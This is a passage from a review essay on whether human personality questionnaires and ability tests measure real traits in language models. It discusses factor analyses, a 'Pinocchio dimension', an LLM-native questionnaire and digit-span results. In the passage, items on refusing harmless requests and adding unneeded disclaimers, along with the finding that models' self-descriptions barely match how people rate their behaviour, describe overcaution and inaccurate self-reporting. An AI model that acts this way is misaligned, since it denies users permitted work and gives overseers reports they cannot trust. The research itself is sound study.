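The factor analyses undermined these conclusions. Peereboom and colleagues couldn't analyse GPT-4 Turbo because it gave identical answers to some questions in every run. On the six-trait questionnaire, the expected structure fitted the human answers only moderately (CFI = 0.75). Fitting it to GPT-3.5's answers produced impossible correlations above 1, and the software found no solution for GPT-4. When the researchers let the data determine the factors, most of the human traits were recognisable, but the first factor in both GPT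 models consisted almost entirely of reversed questions. They couldn't formally test invariance, because that requires the expected structure to hold in each group first.

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't measure the same traits in these models and that the traits may not exist in them. The data support the first conclusion well for this way of using the questionnaires. The second goes beyond the data, because a person who took the test 401 times might not reproduce the six traits either. They say they assume a model resembles a population, and that if it instead resembles an individual, honesty and the dark traits should still correlate negatively. But correlations within one person can have the opposite sign from those between people, as in the earlier example of drinking and anxiety.

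They also infer that the answers to the dark-trait questionnaire contained no latent factor, because the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the KMO check. But the answers passed Bartlett's test, and some questions were almost perfectly predictable from the others. In that case, a low KMO can result from overlap concentrated in small groups of questions rather than from a lack of overlap.

Later studies had similar results with other tests. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) gave six models a questionnaire that measures four styles of humour, and none reproduced the four styles. Subsamples of the human participants agreed closely with one another, so the human pattern was stable enough to be a fair standard for the models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in Big Five scores, and four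 of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, which made them practically one trait.

### One dimension in 45 questionnaires

Something other than human traits might explain how models differ in their answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values and well-being. They computed one score per questionnaire for each model and ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table. The first component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance and the second 12.0 per cent. If the columns were unrelated, the first component of a table this size would explain only about 8 per cent.

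The 47.1 per cent figure depends on how the researchers scored the questionnaires. They weighted each questionnaire's answers by its first factor, which follows the strongest pattern of differences among the models, instead of using the usual trait scores. If one response habit is the strongest pattern in many questionnaires, this method captures it each time, so the usual scoring could give a lower figure.

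Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the "Pinocchio dimension" and think that it partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. They have three kinds of evidence:

- An analysis of the wording linked high correlations with the component to bodily symptoms and emotional distress, but it explained only about 7 per cent of the variation among questions.
- The models disagreed less on some questions when told to answer as a typical human. A score that emphasised those questions correlated with the component at 0.86. Both numbers come from the same original answers, though, so they would agree to some extent anyway.
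- Three psychology students, who didn't know the hypothesis, rated what 300 of the questions were about. Questions about inner life had higher correlations with the component, and questions with socially desirable answers had lower ones.

In a regression with all six of the students' ratings, social desirability had a coefficient of larger magnitude (−0.41) than inner life (0.23), so the name "Pinocchio" describes the weaker of the two associations. The six ratings explained 22 per cent of the variation in how questions relate to the component.

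The researchers suggest that companies train models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. They also note that models from the same company can differ greatly, which is difficult to explain this way. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, in a sample where the highest score was 8.05. Whatever the cause, two models can differ on empathy and mindfulness questionnaires for a single reason that may have little to do with either trait.

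### A questionnaire written for language models

The problem may only be that the questions were meant for people. To test this, Contreras wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers (*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*). Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. A factor analysis of the answers to 240 of the questions gave five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

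The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Alpha is at least 0.93 for every factor, and the factors from the first 15 runs match those from the last 15 with a congruence of at least 0.957. But both sets of runs used the same 25 models, whose answers barely change from run to run, so the match is weak evidence that the factors would hold for other models. Most factors passed a harder check that left out one developer's models at a time, but the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

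Contreras then compared the models' self-descriptions with human ratings of their replies to ordinary prompts. The correlation averaged only 0.09 over the five factors, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so unreliable ratings can't explain the low average. Ratings of guardedness were the most reliable, yet they correlated at −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded.

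Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40, but its interval included zero. With 25 models, the intervals for single factors are wide, so the average is more reliable. The questionnaire's two formats, rating statements and choosing between responses to a scenario, also ranked the models in unrelated orders, even where both covered the same behaviour.

Contreras also had three language models judge the replies. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with these judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The AI judges' ratings correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings, so if a single factor produced the self-reports and both sets of ratings, self-reports should correlate with human ratings at no less than 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The shortfall could be chance in a sample of 25, but it is still a reason not to validate a model's self-description with AI judges alone.

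These results suggest that the human vocabulary doesn't cause the gap between what models say about themselves and what they do. The models may still have stable behavioural traits, because human raters and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved (0.51 on average).

### Tests of ability

Ability tests avoid the problems of self-description, but a question can still work differently for people and models. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues checked individual questions for invariance by looking for those on which students and chatbots had different chances of success despite doing equally well on the rest of the test.

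On a chemistry test with 22 questions, students averaged 71 per cent and chatbots 76 per cent, but their results differed widely on some questions. Students did worse on one question (43 per cent correct, against 92 per cent of chatbot runs) and better on another (78 against 37 per cent). A method based on logistic regression flagged 10 of the 22 questions for differences between students and chatbots, and 10 of the 40 on a university entrance exam.

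The 120 chatbot answer sheets came from only six chatbots, each of which took every test 20 times, so they have the same problem as near-copies on a leaderboard. As a control, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students. This checks for false alarms among independent test-takers, but not for the effect of repeated runs. The largest gaps are too big to come from one or two chatbots, but smaller ones may be less reliable than they look.

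*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 openly available models from 23 families on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared their results with published human data. In one task, digit span, models correctly repeated 75 per cent of nine-digit lists forwards, compared with 33 per cent for people, but only 61 per cent of three-digit lists backwards, compared with 96 per cent for people. A single difference in digit-span ability could not produce both results, because it would have to make models better than people at one version of the task and worse at the other.

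Some tasks also measure something different when converted to text. In a word-learning task, people recalled 7.2 of 16 words on the first attempt and improved with practice. Models recalled 13.5 and didn't improve, because the list was still in their input, so the task hardly tests their memory. Hou and colleagues didn't give the text versions to people, so their comparisons can't separate the effect of the new format from differences between people and models.

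They also asked whether tasks that psychologists group together, such as working-memory tasks, correlate more strongly with one another than with other tasks. They subtracted the average correlation between tasks in different groups from the average correlation within groups. The difference was 0.158 for 345 people who took five of the tasks and −0.022 for the models.

The interval for the difference of 0.180 runs from −0.102 to 0.371, so the grouping could be much stronger in people than in models, or slightly weaker. In another sample of 409 people, the result depended on how the researchers scored a single memory task. One method gave a difference of 0.49, while another gave an interval that included zero.

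The evidence about the models alone is better. Hou and colleagues predicted the scores of model families left out of the estimation, and the psychological groups improved the predictions by only 3 per cent, with an interval from −6 to 6 per cent. Of all 600,600 ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 15 per cent did at least as well. In simulated data with groups as strong as the human estimate, the correct grouping ranked in the top 5 per cent in 97 of 100 trials. The models' scores therefore probably follow the psychological groups less strongly than human scores are estimated to, at least on these text versions. The direct comparison remains inconclusive because the human estimate is itself uncertain.

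### If experts can't interpret a factor

Peereboom and colleagues treat uninterpretable factors as a sign that the models' answers have no meaningful structure. But experts may also fail to interpret a factor because it reflects something people have no word for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that another intelligence organises its knowledge by distinctions unavailable to humans. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls such untranslatable ideas "alien concepts" and conjectures that few or none of them are vital to how models behave. The conjecture is unproven, but if it is right, a factor that nobody can explain is more likely to be an artefact.

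How much an expert's failure to name a factor counts against it depends on what the factor is supposed to reflect. Suppose experts fail to name 90 per cent of factors that are artefacts, 60 per cent of those that reflect traits peculiar to AI models, and 10 per cent of those that reflect human-like traits. A failure then multiplies the odds of an artefact over a human-like trait by nine, but the odds of an artefact over a trait peculiar to AI by only 1.5. These percentages are invented, but their order is plausible. If it holds, a failure is good evidence that the factor isn't a human-like trait such as extraversion, but weak evidence that it reflects no trait at all.

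Some factors also look arbitrary only because researchers expect them to reflect a trait. The factor of reversed questions in the GPT models could come from the tendency to agree that Sühr and colleagues observed. If that tendency varies from run to run, scores on the reversed questions rise and fall together. Scores on the other questions should then move in the opposite direction, unless the models already gave nearly the highest answer to them, so this explanation needs checking against the data. The choice of rotation could also explain the factor.

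Successful interpretations need the same caution, because people can usually think of an explanation for a list of questions. The chemistry experts in the study by Zeinfeld and colleagues knew which questions favoured chatbots before they explained why. The students who rated questions for Plisiecki and colleagues saw neither the models' answers nor the component, so their ratings could have contradicted the proposed interpretation.

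### Abandon human tests, or revalidate them?

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a human test loses its meaning when a language model takes it. The test's loadings come from a human population to which the model doesn't belong. The trait may not carry over either, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* gives the test item "I like to go to parties" as an example, but also warns against concluding too early that models have no dispositions.

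Researchers at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind disagree. They developed a personality test framework for 18 language models, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes as the first scientifically validated one. They check the test against behaviour rather than taking the answers at face value. Gregory Serapio-García, one of the researchers, says in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

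The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* also allows scores to be interpreted as they are for humans if researchers revalidate the trait and the measurement model for language models. It is less clear whether revalidation would succeed. *Personality Without Persons?* reports that Big Five questions adapted for language models can have acceptable content, but the models' answers still didn't form five factors. Writing a new questionnaire doesn't guarantee success either, as Contreras's shows.

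The evidence favours abandoning human questionnaires as measures of a model's own personality, or at least treating their scores as samples of text until the model's behaviour confirms them. Other uses still require human tests. A company that wants to simulate survey respondents has to compare them with real respondents on the same questionnaire, and a school that wants to know whether chatbots can pass its chemistry exam has to give them that exam. Neither has to assume that the model has the trait or ability the test measures in people.
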